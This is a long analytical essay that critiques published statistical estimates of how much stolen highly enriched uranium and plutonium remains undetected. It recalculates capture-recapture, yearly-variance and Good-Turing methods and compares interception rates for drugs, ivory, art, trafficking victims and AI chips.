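The ivory trend model can show whether the illegal trade is growing, but not how large it is. To estimate its size, researchers model how many elephants poachers killed, multiply by an average of 6.7 kg of ivory per animal, and compare the result with the weight seized. If authorities seize 6.7 tonnes, the ivory of 1,000 elephants, an interception rate of 19 percent by weight would mean that poachers killed about 5,300 elephants, and a rate of 4 percent would mean that they killed 25,000.

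The ivory range is probably somewhat too low. Stanev and Fetter took their seizure data from a list of large-scale cases kept by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, so the numerator leaves out small seizures. Delays between poaching and seizure also make the comparison less precise.

The closest nuclear equivalent of a dead elephant is a gap in a plant's inventory, but accounting errors can easily hide a small theft.

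A stolen painting, like stolen nuclear material, usually has an owner who notices the loss. The 6 to 20 percent figure for art is a recovery rate, not the share of transfers caught. Police may find a painting after it has passed through several hands, so one recovery can represent several successful transfers as well as one seizure. The same is true of stolen uranium that turns up years later.

### Border crossings: counting repeat attempts

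Many people whom border agents catch and send back try to cross again. The US Department of Homeland Security uses these repeat attempts to estimate how many crossers it misses, and the federal law on border metrics lists data on repeat crossers among the sources it may use. The calculation is:

chance of being caught = people caught again ÷ people who tried again

Agents know the numerator, the number of people caught again, from fingerprints and other records. They don't know the denominator, the number who tried again, because they don't see the people who succeeded. Suppose agents send back 1,000 people and later catch 400 of them again.

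| Share who try again | People who try again | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 40% |
| 75% | 750 | 53% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% |

Surveys of migrants can help to narrow this down, although people may not answer truthfully about an illegal journey.

When the chance of capture is known, dividing the number caught by that chance gives an estimate of the total number of attempts. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews this method among others. In the earlier border example, agents stopped 800 people and watched 200 get away. If repeat attempts put the chance of capture at 53 percent, there were about 1,500 attempts. Of the roughly 700 that succeeded, agents saw 200 but failed to stop them, and did not detect the other 500.

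The method assumes that second attempts are as risky as first ones. People who have failed once may choose a better guide, or may have less money and take a worse route.

Nuclear smugglers who are caught rarely get a second try, because the police keep the material and courts often imprison the seller. The Armenian courier caught in 2003, who supplied the uranium seized in Tbilisi in 2010, is an exception, but one repeat offender is far too few to base an estimate on.

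Even if the interception rate were known, a small number of seizures would make the estimate of total attempts imprecise. If authorities stop 20 percent of shipments on average and have made 20 seizures, the best estimate is 100 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 20 from chance alone.

### Trafficking victims: comparing overlapping lists

Police and charities each record some victims of human trafficking, and some victims appear on more than one list. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many victims are on none of them. Biologists developed the method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish were in the next catch. When it is applied to lists from different organisations, it is called multiple systems estimation.

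Suppose that the police know of 100 victims, a charity knows of 80, and 20 people are on both lists. The police therefore know a quarter of the charity's clients (20 out of 80). If they also know a quarter of all victims, the total is 400. The general formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The two lists name 160 different people, so an estimated 240 are unknown to both organisations.

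The best-known use of the method is the statistician Bernard Silverman's 2014 estimate for the Home Office that the United Kingdom had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The estimate helped prepare the way for the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. Silverman started from 2,744 recorded victims, only 221 of whom appeared on more than one list. His estimate implied that organisations had recorded 21 to 27 percent of the total.

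Whitehead and colleagues criticised such estimates as unreliable in 2019, and several of the researchers behind the main slavery studies replied that the critics had misunderstood the method. Binette and Steorts (2021) reanalysed the public data to see who was right. They note in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that epidemiologists had almost the same argument in 1999.

Binette and Steorts found that the British estimate depends heavily on a technical choice. The software allows for a link between two lists only if the link passes a threshold of statistical significance. With a threshold of 0.02, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10,000 to 15,000 victims. A very slightly lower threshold widens it to between 10,000 and 30,000, so the recorded share could be as low as 9 percent. Adding or removing a few cases also widens the interval, and they conclude that the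 narrow interval appears to be a fluke.

Binette and Steorts got better results from another test. Local authorities had recorded 94 of the British victims, and 40 of these were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts hid the total of 94 and tried to estimate it from the 40. They repeated this with ten other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The 95 percent interval from the software used for British data contained the true total about 90 percent of the time, and the software's estimates were on average about 16 percent too low. Estimates from three alternative models were on average 25 to 41 percent too low. These averages leave out one Dutch list that had no overlap with the others.

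They call these results highly encouraging, but everyone in the test had already come to the attention of at least one organisation. The test could not include people whom nobody has recorded, who matter most for the estimate.

#### When the lists are not independent

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the police refer victims to the charity, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. If victims avoid the police after finding the charity, the overlap shrinks and the total is too high.

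Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, deal with this by giving a range. They describe the link between two lists by an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of being on the charity's list are three times as high for people whom the police know as for people whom they don't. For two lists, the number of people on neither is:

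hidden = odds ratio × (only on first list) × (only on second list) ÷ (on both)

In the example, 80 people are only on the police list and 60 are only on the charity's, so the estimated number of hidden victims is 240 times the odds ratio. An analyst who can say only that the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 3 would estimate 120 to 720 hidden victims and 280 to 880 in total. This range is less useful to a minister than the single figure of 400, but it is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that the odds ratio is exactly 1.

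Lists can be linked even when the organisations never communicate, because some victims are easier to find than others and both organisations find the same ones. Binette and Steorts prove that the two-list formula always gives too low a total in large samples if each person is as likely to appear on one list as on the other, but some people are more likely to appear than others. In one of their examples, the lists together include 20 percent of the victims. If there were 900 victims, the lists would include 180 and the formula would give a total of only 500.

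With more lists, analysts can estimate some of these links, but they must always make one assumption about how all the lists interact that they can't test with the data. Adding lists beyond the third did little to reduce the error in the model that Binette and Steorts examined. Small samples make the problem worse. The New Orleans study had 185 victims, of whom 12 were on more than one list. Different models gave similar totals, mainly because there was too little overlap to measure any links and the models all ended up close to assuming independence.

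An analyst could try the same comparison with the ITDB and newspaper reports of nuclear seizures. The lists would not be independent, since journalists often learn of a seizure from the government that reports it to the ITDB. Even with perfect lists, the comparison would mostly estimate the number of seizures, because a sale that no police force noticed has almost no chance of appearing on either list.

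### The cocaine network model

Maps of drug routes often rely on seizures too, even though seizure data are biased towards countries with good police. A common method assumes that a country's incoming cocaine divides between routes in proportion to the seizures on each, so a route with no seizures appears to carry no cocaine.

Peters and colleagues, whose model appeared in September 2026, start from the traffickers' choices instead. They connect 224 countries and territories by land borders and container shipping, then give each link a risk of interception. The risk depends on seven features, including corruption, port traffic and distance from the places that produce cocaine. The model sends cocaine from producers to users in whatever way minimises:

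total risk = sum over all links of (risk on the link × cocaine sent along it)

Every country must also balance:

production + arrivals = seizures + consumption + departures

Unadjusted, the model would send all the cocaine over the few safest links. Peters and colleagues therefore vary each risk at random by up to 20 percent, run the model 100 times and average the results. This spreads the cocaine over more routes, as real traffickers do to limit their losses.

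The model's score is the share of the weight seized on individual links that its flows could account for. If police seized 10 tons on a link, a modeled flow of 6 tons would account for 6 of them, and a modeled flow of 50 tons would account for all 10. The model scores much better than a version in which every link is equally risky. It also suggests that seizure-based maps exaggerate the Netherlands' role as a transit country, because authorities there intercept so much.

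Peters and colleagues describe the seizures on each link as external validation, but they also used them to choose the model's settings, which makes the check weaker than that description suggests. They tried thousands of combinations of three settings and kept the 100 that fitted the seizures best, while the simpler version had no such settings to adjust. A stronger test would be to choose the settings using some years or routes and score the model on others.

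The model also can't be used to estimate the world interception rate, because each country's total seizures and the world's total production are inputs. It only calculates which routes the rest took. That could still be useful to a customs service deciding where to send inspectors. When Peters and colleagues raised the risk on some routes in the model, cocaine moved to others, so fewer seizures on a newly guarded route doesn't necessarily mean that less is getting through overall.

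There are no country totals for illicit HEU supply or demand to balance, so a map of low-risk routes would give little evidence of whether anyone was using them.

### Smuggled AI chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made a similar estimate for export-controlled computer chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

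The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so any interception rate based on it is very uncertain. If authorities had stopped another 10,000 chips, they would have caught 50 percent by the low estimate but 7 percent by the median. Yet chips should be easier to count than uranium, because a few companies make them and keep sales records, and buyers run them in large data centres, often for years.

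### The argument by analogy

If nobody can measure nuclear smuggling directly, one option is to assume that it resembles other smuggling. Williams and Woessner (1996) made this argument early, in *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling*. They wrote that only a small part of almost any illicit market is visible, and they saw no reason for nuclear material to be an exception. Police seized at most 40 percent of the drugs entering the United States and had much less experience with uranium. Williams and Woessner therefore thought it foolish to believe that authorities were stopping more than 80 percent of the nuclear trade.

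The 80 percent figure seems to be a deliberately generous upper limit that allows for nuclear smuggling being much easier to stop than drug smuggling. It does not follow from the 40 percent figure. Williams and Woessner add that even a small leak could be disastrous. This point doesn't depend on the drug analogy, because it rests on one estimate they cite that a bomb needs 1 to 8 kg of plutonium.

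The iceberg remains a popular metaphor for undetected trafficking. In *Nuclear Smuggling*, Bunn asked about the small amounts of highly enriched uranium that kept turning up, "of which iceberg are we seeing the tip?" An essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that a large hidden part could exist because an insider who took small quantities over a long period might go undetected for years.

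Stanev and Fetter also rely on the analogy, citing Foss's Simons Center article *Plutonium and Picasso* for the claim that nuclear smuggling has the same characteristics as other smuggling. Foss compares it with art theft in particular, because both involve small, well-guarded objects that are hard to sell and attract many hoaxes. Foss's sentence about these shared characteristics begins with "Anecdotal evidence shows", but Stanev and Fetter leave out that qualification when they quote it.

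One objection to applying drug interception rates to nuclear material is that the smugglers operate differently. *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies* describes nuclear smuggling as mostly the work of lone opportunists and small criminal groups, for whom a single detection means failure. A drug organisation sends shipments regularly and fails only if it loses too many. The interception rate for cocaine therefore partly reflects how many losses traffickers will accept. Someone with one stolen jar of uranium cannot spread the risk across many shipments, so there is little reason to expect the two rates to match. The nuclear rate could be higher, because amateurs make mistakes, or lower, because police have few chances to learn from earlier shipments.

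The detected nuclear trade also includes many cases that aren't nuclear smuggling. Williams and Woessner report 707 incidents in Germany from 1991 to 1994, counting both real and fake ones. The DSTO's count for Germany from 1991 to 1995 is at least 75. The two sources may define incidents differently, but if most detected cases are swindles, many undetected ones may be too. An expert interviewed by SIPRI said that government stings had created a market in some cases. If a market exists only because of stings, there are no undetected transfers in it to estimate.

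The comparison is also biased toward large markets. Researchers can estimate interception rates for cocaine and ivory because cocaine has millions of users and the ivory trade kills thousands of elephants. A trade with a handful of sellers and almost no known buyers would not appear in the comparison. Low interception rates in large markets are a good reason not to assume that police catch nearly all nuclear smugglers, but they give little basis for deciding whether police catch 10 percent or 60 percent of them.

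## Statistical estimates of nuclear material at large

Stanev and Fetter tried to calculate how much stolen highly enriched uranium and plutonium was still missing, and found no earlier attempt in the open literature. They started from the 21 known seizures, rounded the total seized to 20 kg, and used three methods to estimate what share of all the stolen material this was. A fourth calculation allowed for shipments larger than any that had been seized. They concluded that 90 to 250 kg remained outside government control.

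| Method | Recovered share | Still missing (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other illegal markets | 18–24% | 60–90 |
| Yearly variation in seizures, leaving out 1994 | 24% | 60 |
| Yearly variation, corrected | 15% | 110 |
| Capture-recapture | 20% | 80 |
| Summary of the above | about 20% (11–34%) | about 80 (40–110) |
| After adjusting for large shipments | – | about 180 (90–250) |

If the 20 kg that police recovered is a share *t* of the material, then 20 × (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* kg is still missing. For example, if they recovered 20 percent, 80 kg is missing.

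Four results near 20 percent would be fairly good evidence if the methods were sound and independent. On recalculation, most of the agreement disappears.

### Guessing the recovered share from other markets

The first method describes uncertainty about the recovered share with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. When both are 1, the curve is flat, so every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The chance that less than *X* kg is missing is then *X* ÷ (*X* + 20).

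| Chance that less than this is missing | Published (kg) | From the formula (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 120 | 180 |
| 96% | 200 | 480 |

The last two published figures are wrong. The formula gives an 86 percent chance that less than 120 kg is missing and a 91 percent chance that less than 200 kg is missing.

Stanev and Fetter call the flat curve unbiased because it assumes only that recovery is random. They compare it to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's argument that something encountered at a random moment in its existence has a 50 percent chance of lasting for another one-third to three times its present age. The same reasoning gives a 50 percent chance that between 7 and 60 kg is missing. But the flat curve is itself an assumption. It implies even odds that police have recovered more than half of all stolen weapon-usable material, which few people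 who study smuggling would accept without evidence.

The paper then replaces the flat curve with four curves based on the shares of drugs, ivory, guns and art that are seized. The 10th percentiles of these curves fall between 6 and 10 percent, and the 90th percentiles between 35 and 45 percent. The resulting estimates of missing material have medians of 65 to 95 kg and 90th percentiles of 180 to 320 kg. Both ranges are consistent with the formula. The paper describes these results as significantly higher than those from the flat curve. That is true of the medians, but the lowest of the new 90th percentiles, 180 kg, is the same as the corrected flat-curve figure.

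A bigger problem is that this method barely uses the nuclear seizures. The 20 kg seized scales the final estimate but does not affect the curves, so the recovered share would be the same if police had seized 2 kg or 200 kg. The method adds a probability distribution to the previous section's argument by analogy, and its results are no more reliable than that analogy.

The calculation also does not account for chance, which matters because seven seizures make up almost all the weight. Even if police were known to catch exactly 20 percent of shipments that size, the estimate of what they missed would be 76 kg, give or take 32 kg.

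### Estimating the rate from yearly variation

The second method does use seizure data to estimate the rate. Suppose that smugglers make exactly *N* attempts every year and that police catch each one with probability *q*. If *q* is 100 percent, police make *N* seizures every year and the count never varies. If *q* is very low, the count varies about as much as any rare event does, with a variance close to its mean. In general, this binomial model gives:

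mean = *Nq*

variance = *Nq*(1 − *q*)

so *q* = 1 − variance ÷ mean

Twenty-one seizures over two decades are too few to estimate the interception rate, so Stanev and Fetter use profit-motivated cases involving any radioactive material in the Black Sea region, taken from Zaitseva and Steinhäusler. These cases averaged 6.0 a year from 1991 to 2012, with a variance of 8.1. The formula gives an interception rate of −35 percent.

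A negative rate is impossible, so they remove 1994, which had 15 cases, from the 22 years of data. The mean falls to 5.6 and the variance to 4.3, and the rate becomes 24 percent (23 percent from the rounded figures). Removing one year therefore changes the estimate from impossible to plausible. They acknowledge that leaving out the busiest year artificially lowers the variance and probably makes the rate too high.

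Their correction keeps the 1994 data. They group the years into random pairs, which average 12 cases each, and multiply the model's standard deviation by an inflation factor φ to match the extra variation in the data. They find that the inflated model fits when *N* is slightly below 100. They give the rate as about 15 percent, but 12 cases out of 100 attempts is 12 percent. At 12 percent, about 147 kg would be missing instead of 110.

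There is a more serious problem with φ. The paper defines it by:

φ² = sample variance ÷ mean

The inflated model variance is φ² × mean × (1 − *q*), which equals the sample variance × (1 − *q*). Setting this equal to the sample variance gives *q* = 0 and an infinite *N*, whatever the data. A finite answer can appear only if the two variances are calculated slightly differently. For example, dividing by 11 pairs in one place and by 10 in the other would give a rate of 1 in 11, or 9 percent, for any set of seizure counts. The paper doesn't give enough detail to show where its 15 percent came from, but that figure can't measure the share of smugglers police catch.

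### Why yearly counts cannot reveal the rate

A better correction would not rescue the method. It works only if the number of attempts is the same every year, and there is no reason to expect that of people who steal uranium. A more natural starting point is that attempts happen independently at some average rate λ, so that the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. Police catch each attempt with probability *q*. To get the chance of exactly *s* seizures, add up the chances for every possible number of attempts *a*:

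P(*s*) = Σ [exp(−λ) λᵃ ÷ *a*!] × [*a*! ÷ (*s*! (*a* − *s*)!)] × *q*ˢ (1 − *q*)ᵃ⁻ˢ, for all *a* ≥ *s*

The two *a*! terms cancel. Writing *m* for the number of missed attempts, *a* − *s*, gives:

P(*s*) = [exp(−λ) (λ*q*)ˢ ÷ *s*!] × Σ [λ(1 − *q*)]ᵐ ÷ *m*!, for all *m* ≥ 0

The sum is the series for exp(λ(1 − *q*)), so:

P(*s*) = exp(−λ*q*) (λ*q*)ˢ ÷ *s*!

The number of seizures also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean and variance both equal to λ*q*. Because the distribution depends only on this product, seizure counts alone cannot separate λ from *q*, however long and accurate the records are. Police who catch 50 percent of 12 attempts a year, 10 percent of 60 or 1 percent of 600 will all average 6 seizures a year, with the same distribution of yearly totals.

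Under this model, the numbers of shipments seized and missed in a year are also independent for given λ and *q*, so a year with many seizures is no more likely than any other to have had many missed shipments. *Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions* (2016), a paper on counting birds, uses the same independence between observed and unobserved numbers.

The same algebra shows what the variance method measures when attempts vary by some other amount. If the yearly number of attempts has mean *M* and variance *V*, the method gives on average, in a long record:

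estimated rate = *q* × (1 − *V* ÷ *M*)

With a true rate of 20 percent, the estimate is also 20 percent if the number of attempts does not vary. The estimate falls to 10 percent if the variance of attempts is half the mean, and to zero if the variance equals the mean. If the variance is 2.75 times the mean, the estimate is −35 percent, the same as the estimate from the Black Sea data.

Those data are also compatible with a simple Poisson process. With a mean of 6, such a process would produce a variance at least as large as the one observed in about 13 percent of 22-year records. Without 1994, a variance as low as 4.3 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, even before accounting for the removal of the busiest year. So the 24 percent estimate could easily come from data that contain no information about the interception rate.

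Stanev and Fetter partly concede this in an endnote, where they write that treating the number of attempts as Poisson-distributed would be more realistic and would invalidate their variance formula. They still use the formula, and its result remains in the summary table.

Statisticians in other fields have also struggled to estimate the number of attempts and the detection rate together, even when the number of attempts is constant. *A Graph-Prediction-Based Approach for Debiasing Underreported Data* (2023) traces the problem back to early work by Whitaker, Fisher and Haldane, and describes the standard estimates as exceptionally sensitive to small changes in the counts. *Posterior analysis of n in the binomial (n,p) problem* (2018) describes them as highly irregular when the rate is low, the case that matters most for smuggling.

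Ecologists who count unmarked animals have the same problem. Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N-mixture models*, tested how these models perform when observers count some animals twice, the population changes over time, or the chance of detection changes. Small problems of each kind caused large errors, and standard tests of fit were unlikely to reveal them. The nuclear record probably has all three problems, and they are unlikely to be small.

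The usual remedy is to use other information. Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N-mixture models for count data*, advise anyone who needs an absolute population size to collect extra data on the chance of detection. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) similarly calls for contextual data on reporting and on the underlying events, the kind of data the ivory model uses.

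### Ordinary radioactive sources in place of HEU

Even if the Black Sea figure were a good estimate for radioactive material in general, it might not apply to HEU. Stanev and Fetter argue that it might, because police and border officers usually don't know the physical properties of what they are looking for. But they also say HEU might be harder to catch, because smugglers who know what they have should take more care with it, and because HEU is weakly radioactive, so detectors are less likely to find it.

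The second reason probably matters less than they feared. They did not know how many seizures began with a detector, but only 12 of the 130 profit-motivated cases were border interceptions, so detectors at border posts can't have produced more than 9 percent of those cases. But police who hear of HEU for sale will presumably work harder on the case than they would on a stolen gauge. It isn't clear which way the substitution biases the result.

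The choice of region is harder to defend. Stanev and Fetter say that the Black Sea countries account for more than half of the HEU and plutonium seizures and more than 85 percent of the weight (their table gives 83 percent). The region's shares are this large only if Russia is included, and the yearly counts almost certainly leave Russia out. They average 6.0 over 22 years, or 132 cases, which is close to the 134 profit-motivated cases that the country table in Zaitseva and Steinhäusler lists for the other countries together. Russia has another 97. Without Russia, the region accounts for 5 of the 21 seizures and 1.4 percent of the weight.

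Converting missed attempts into missing kilograms also overstates the stock if holders keep trying to sell the same material, as some of the known sellers did. If someone tries to sell the same jar of uranium once a year for five years, the model counts five attempts. Four failures to catch him would count as four missed shipments, although there is only one jar. At an interception rate of 15 percent per attempt, he has a 56 percent chance of being caught by the fifth try.

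### Linked seizures as recaptures

The third method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. Police don't release uranium after seizing it, so Stanev and Fetter count a recapture when two seizures seem to come from the same source. They use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. In its basic form, as *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) gives it, the population is:

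*N* = number of different animals seen + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is the number of animals caught once and *f*₂ is the number caught twice. If nearly every animal in the nets is new, many others have probably never been caught.

The nuclear version treats each year as a separate trap and subtracts a term for cases in the same year, since a recapture has to happen in a different trap:

*N* = *S* + (*f*₁² − Σ*Z*ᵢ²) ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

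*S* is the number of seizures and *Z*ᵢ the number of unrepeated cases in year *i*. The paper assumes a single recapture, the Paris sample of 2001, which matched the Rousse sample of 1999. That makes *S* = 21, *f*₁ = 20 and *f*₂ = 1. From the dated list of seizures, the yearly values of *Z* are 1, 3, 6 and 3 for 1992 to 1995, then 1 in 1999, 2 in 2000, and 1 in each of four later years. Their squares add up to 64, so:

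*N* = 21 + (400 − 64) ÷ 2 = 189

The paper reports about 105, which is the result if the denominator is 2 × (*f*₂ + 1), since 21 + 336 ÷ 4 = 105. The same change reproduces the paper's other two results, 71 with two recaptures and about 115 with the Chelyabinsk case, so the calculation evidently used *f*₂ + 1 and the printed formula omits the + 1. The disputed dates of the last Georgian and Moldovan seizures make no difference, because each is alone in its year whichever date is used. The paper also says that with no recaptures the estimate would be infinite, as it should be, which is true of the printed formula, but the version that gives 105 would give 209.

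The published standard deviation of about 70 does follow from the printed variance formula. Two standard deviations below 105 is a negative number of items.

#### Counting the links

Stanev and Fetter chose one recapture as the most conservative assumption, because the other links were uncertain. This is cautious about the forensic evidence, but it raises the estimate, since fewer recaptures imply a larger hidden population. Given the linked series in Georgia, and in Bavaria and the Czech Republic, the 21 seizures came from at most 14 sources. The St Petersburg, Moscow and Elektrostal material may also have come from the same fuel plant, which would reduce the number of sources to 12.

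Applying the formula to sources, with each source counted once per year, gives much lower totals:

| Links accepted | Sources seen | Seen in one year only | Estimated total, *f*₂ + 1 | Estimated total, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rousse and Paris (the paper's count) | 21 | 20 | 105 | 189 |
| Three linked series | 14 | 11 | 37 | 59 |
| Three series and the fuel plant | 12 | 8 | 23 | 34 |

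*f*₂ is 1 in every row. In the last two rows, the Bavarian and Czech source is the one seen in exactly two years, and each of the other series appears in three years. The estimate ranges from 23 to 189, depending on which links the analyst accepts and which version of the formula is right.

The first row also confuses seizures with sources. If 21 seizures include one pair from the same source, there are 20 different sources, 19 of which appeared once. Correcting this lowers the total only slightly, from 105 to about 95. The larger mistake is treating the total as a number of seizures. Chao's formula estimates the number of sources, but the paper subtracts 21 from 105 and multiplies the remaining 84 by the average weight of a seizure to get 80 kg.

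If three series of seizures are treated as linked, the estimate is that about 23 sources have never appeared. If each held 1.4 kg, the average amount police have seized per known source, together they would hold about 32 kg. This total excludes any material still held by the people behind the 14 known sources, such as the stock that the Rousse, Paris and Chisinau sellers claimed to have. A single large stock of this kind could exceed 32 kg.

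The comparison with animals is also imperfect because the standard method for estimating population size assumes that nothing enters or leaves during the study, as Fewster (2015) explains in *Capture Recapture*. Between 1992 and 2011, thieves took new material, police seized some, and buyers may have taken some off the market.

Some sources also can't be caught twice. When police arrested the Podolsk engineer, they may well have recovered everything he had. *A Modification of Chao's Lower Bound* (2018) shows that Chao's formula can severely overestimate a population if some members become uncatchable after their first capture. Its example is police data on domestic violence, where some offenders stop after the first contact. But as with the lists of trafficking victims, the estimate is too low if some members are much harder to catch than others. The size of either error is unknown.

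### Shipments larger than any seen

The largest seizure on the list is 4.5 kg. Multiplying the number of missing items by the average seizure (0.94 kg) assumes that the missing items are similar in size to the seized ones, with none much larger. The fourth calculation relaxes this assumption with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating the frequency of species nobody has seen.

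Suppose a biologist catches 100 insects and finds five species that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next insect has a 5 percent chance of belonging to a new species. Stanev and Fetter treat each 1 kg range of weights as a species. Of the 21 seizures, two are the only ones in their ranges, 3–4 kg and 4–5 kg, so the estimated chance of a shipment in an unseen range, above 5 kg, is 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5 percent.

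They then choose an exponential curve for shipment weights that has this chance of exceeding 5 kg:

exp(−5γ) = 0.095, so γ = 0.47 and the average is 1 ÷ 0.47 = 2.13 kg

The new average is 2.24 times the earlier one, so the paper multiplies the missing weight by that factor. This raises the central estimate from 80 to 180 kg and the range from 40–110 to 90–250 kg. The arithmetic is right, but the new curve fits the known seizures badly, as the paper acknowledges. The curve puts about 37 percent of shipments below 1 kg, while 67 percent of the seizures were that small.

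The answer also depends on the width of the ranges, because weights don't come in species:

| Width of each range | Ranges with one seizure | Estimated chance of an unseen range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 kg | 8 | 38% |
| 1 kg | 2 | 9.5% |
| 2.5 kg | 0 | 0% |

Stanev and Fetter defend a range width of 1 kg on the grounds that it gives a smooth distribution. Smoothness is a fair reason to reject a width of 0.125 kg, which leaves many ranges below 5 kg empty. But a width of 2.5 kg also gives a smooth distribution, and it removes the correction entirely.

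The formula is better suited to estimating the chance that the next seizure will come from a source nobody has seen before, because sources are real categories. With three linked series, 11 of the 21 seizures came from sources that appeared only once, so the estimate is 52 percent. Counting the fuel plant as a fourth series lowers it to 38 percent. Either way, there is a substantial chance that the next HEU seizure would reveal a theft that police had seen no sign of.

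The 90–250 kg range has one more discrepancy. The summary table gives recovered shares of 11 to 34 percent. A 34 percent share implies that 39 kg is missing, which matches the printed 40, but an 11 percent share implies 162 kg rather than the printed 110. An appendix to the same paper uses the full range of shares for its total. Treating the main estimate the same way gives 40–160 kg before the Good-Turing correction and about 90–360 kg after it.

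### What the Chelyabinsk case changes

That appendix repeats the calculations with one more case, the 18.5 kg of HEU that employees reportedly tried to divert from a facility in Chelyabinsk in 1998. The estimated recovery rates barely change, because one extra case makes little difference to a count. The weights change a lot:

| | Without Chelyabinsk | With Chelyabinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Total seized | 19.7 kg | 38.2 kg |
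| Central estimate of missing material | 80 kg | 160 kg |
| After the Good-Turing correction | 180 kg | 230 kg |
| Range after the correction | 90–250 kg | 100–430 kg |

The corrected estimate rises less because the average known shipment is now heavier, which lowers the multiplier from 2.24 to 1.43. The correction should behave this way, since it is meant to allow for large shipments before any are found. But it allows for them only weakly. Under the curve fitted without Chelyabinsk, a shipment has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of weighing 18.5 kg or more. If the Chelyabinsk case was real, the curve greatly understates the probability of very large shipments, and the estimates probably leave out much of the risk from rare, large thefts.

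Apart from the doubts about whether it happened, the case doesn't seem to belong in the total because, according to the available accounts, the group was stopped before it removed any material. HEU that never left the plant was never outside government control, so it can't count toward the share of such material that was recovered. It would belong in a separate calculation of the share of attempted thefts that plants prevent.

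### How many bombs the missing material could make

Stanev and Fetter describe 250 kg of missing material as enough for up to ten nuclear weapons because they divide it by the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg. But the significant quantity is measured in uranium-235, and the 19.35 kg of seized HEU contained only about 9.4 kg of it, or 49 percent. (The analyst Rensselaer Lee, quoted in Kershner (2014), in *Trafficking Nuclear and Radiological Materials*, gives the same 9.4 kg for 1992 to 2006.) If the missing material has the same proportion of uranium-235, 250 kg contains about five significant quantities, and the central estimate of 180 kg contains between three and four. A skilled bomb-maker might need less than a significant quantity, so these aren't upper limits on the number of bombs.

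Dividing the total by the amount needed for one bomb also assumes that one buyer could collect it all. In the capture-recapture estimate, the 80 kg is spread over 84 items of about 1 kg each. Even with the Good-Turing curve, the chance that any one item weighs more than 25 kg is less than 1 in 100,000. So the model that produces "up to ten nuclear weapons" also implies that almost nobody holds enough for one. A buyer would have to find dozens of sellers, and each purchase would give the police another chance to intervene. These methods can't detect a bomb's worth of material held in one place, which US intelligence officials believe exists.

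### Caveats, responses and other approaches

Stanev and Fetter acknowledge that their methods are weak. They call the estimates a preliminary attempt that might be systematically too high or too low. They describe the assumptions behind capture-recapture as "highly questionable", and point out that governments may have unpublished data that could improve the results. Most readers will remember the range in the abstract, which gives only a brief warning about uncertainty and potential bias.

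No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper. The *Editors' Note* introducing it in Science & Global Security asked readers to treat the estimate with "considerable caution" because some assumptions were untested and the black market was poorly understood. It also gave the range as 80 to 250 kg, not 90 to 250.

Most other studies of nuclear trafficking don't estimate a total. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* acknowledges that nobody has measured the threat precisely, and describes the known leakage from Russia as small. Kershner, a US Army officer, uses "seizure rate" to mean how often seizures happen, not what share of smuggling they stop. He counts 543 seizures of nuclear and radiological material from 1977 to 2001, or one every 16 days, and 156 from 2002 to May 2011, or one every 22 days. He calculates that the rate fell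 by 27 percent, but the decline is 24 percent if the intervals aren't rounded.

He offers two explanations, that there was less material to smuggle (a fall in λ, in the notation of the Poisson model) or that smugglers had become better at avoiding capture (a fall in *q*). His data measure only the product λ*q*, so they can't be used to tell which one fell, and he doesn't claim that they can. He argues that nobody can be certain a hidden market exists without a complete, regularly checked inventory of the world's nuclear material.

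Another approach is to count thefts instead of seizures. UIA, which publishes an encyclopedia of world problems, cites a DSTO figure of about 40 kg of weapon-usable material stolen from former Soviet facilities in the 1990s. If all the seized material came from those thefts, police had recovered about half. But 40 kg is suspiciously close to the 38 kg total for Chelyabinsk and the known seizures, so the figure may include little that police hadn't already found.

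Researchers could also use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities and combining the answers. Stanev and Fetter mention it as an alternative and note that others have used it to estimate the effects of air pollution and climate change, and how well nuclear fuel cycles resist proliferation. Experts on smuggling could consider factors that the formulas leave out, such as how sellers find buyers. However, they have mostly studied the same 21 seizures and have rarely been able to find out whether their guesses were right. Intelligence officers may know about offers that never led to a seizure, which would be additional evidence if they were willing to share it.

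### Which conclusions survive

The three methods' apparent agreement on a rate of about 20 percent is not meaningful, because they measure different things. The comparison with other markets concerns the share of weight recovered, the yearly variation concerns the share of shipments caught, and capture-recapture concerns the share of sources detected among those that lose at least one shipment. These rates can differ greatly in the same market. The rate by weight is an assumption, the rate by shipment can't be estimated from the counts, and the rate by source rises from 20 percent to 38 percent when the analyst accepts the three linked series.

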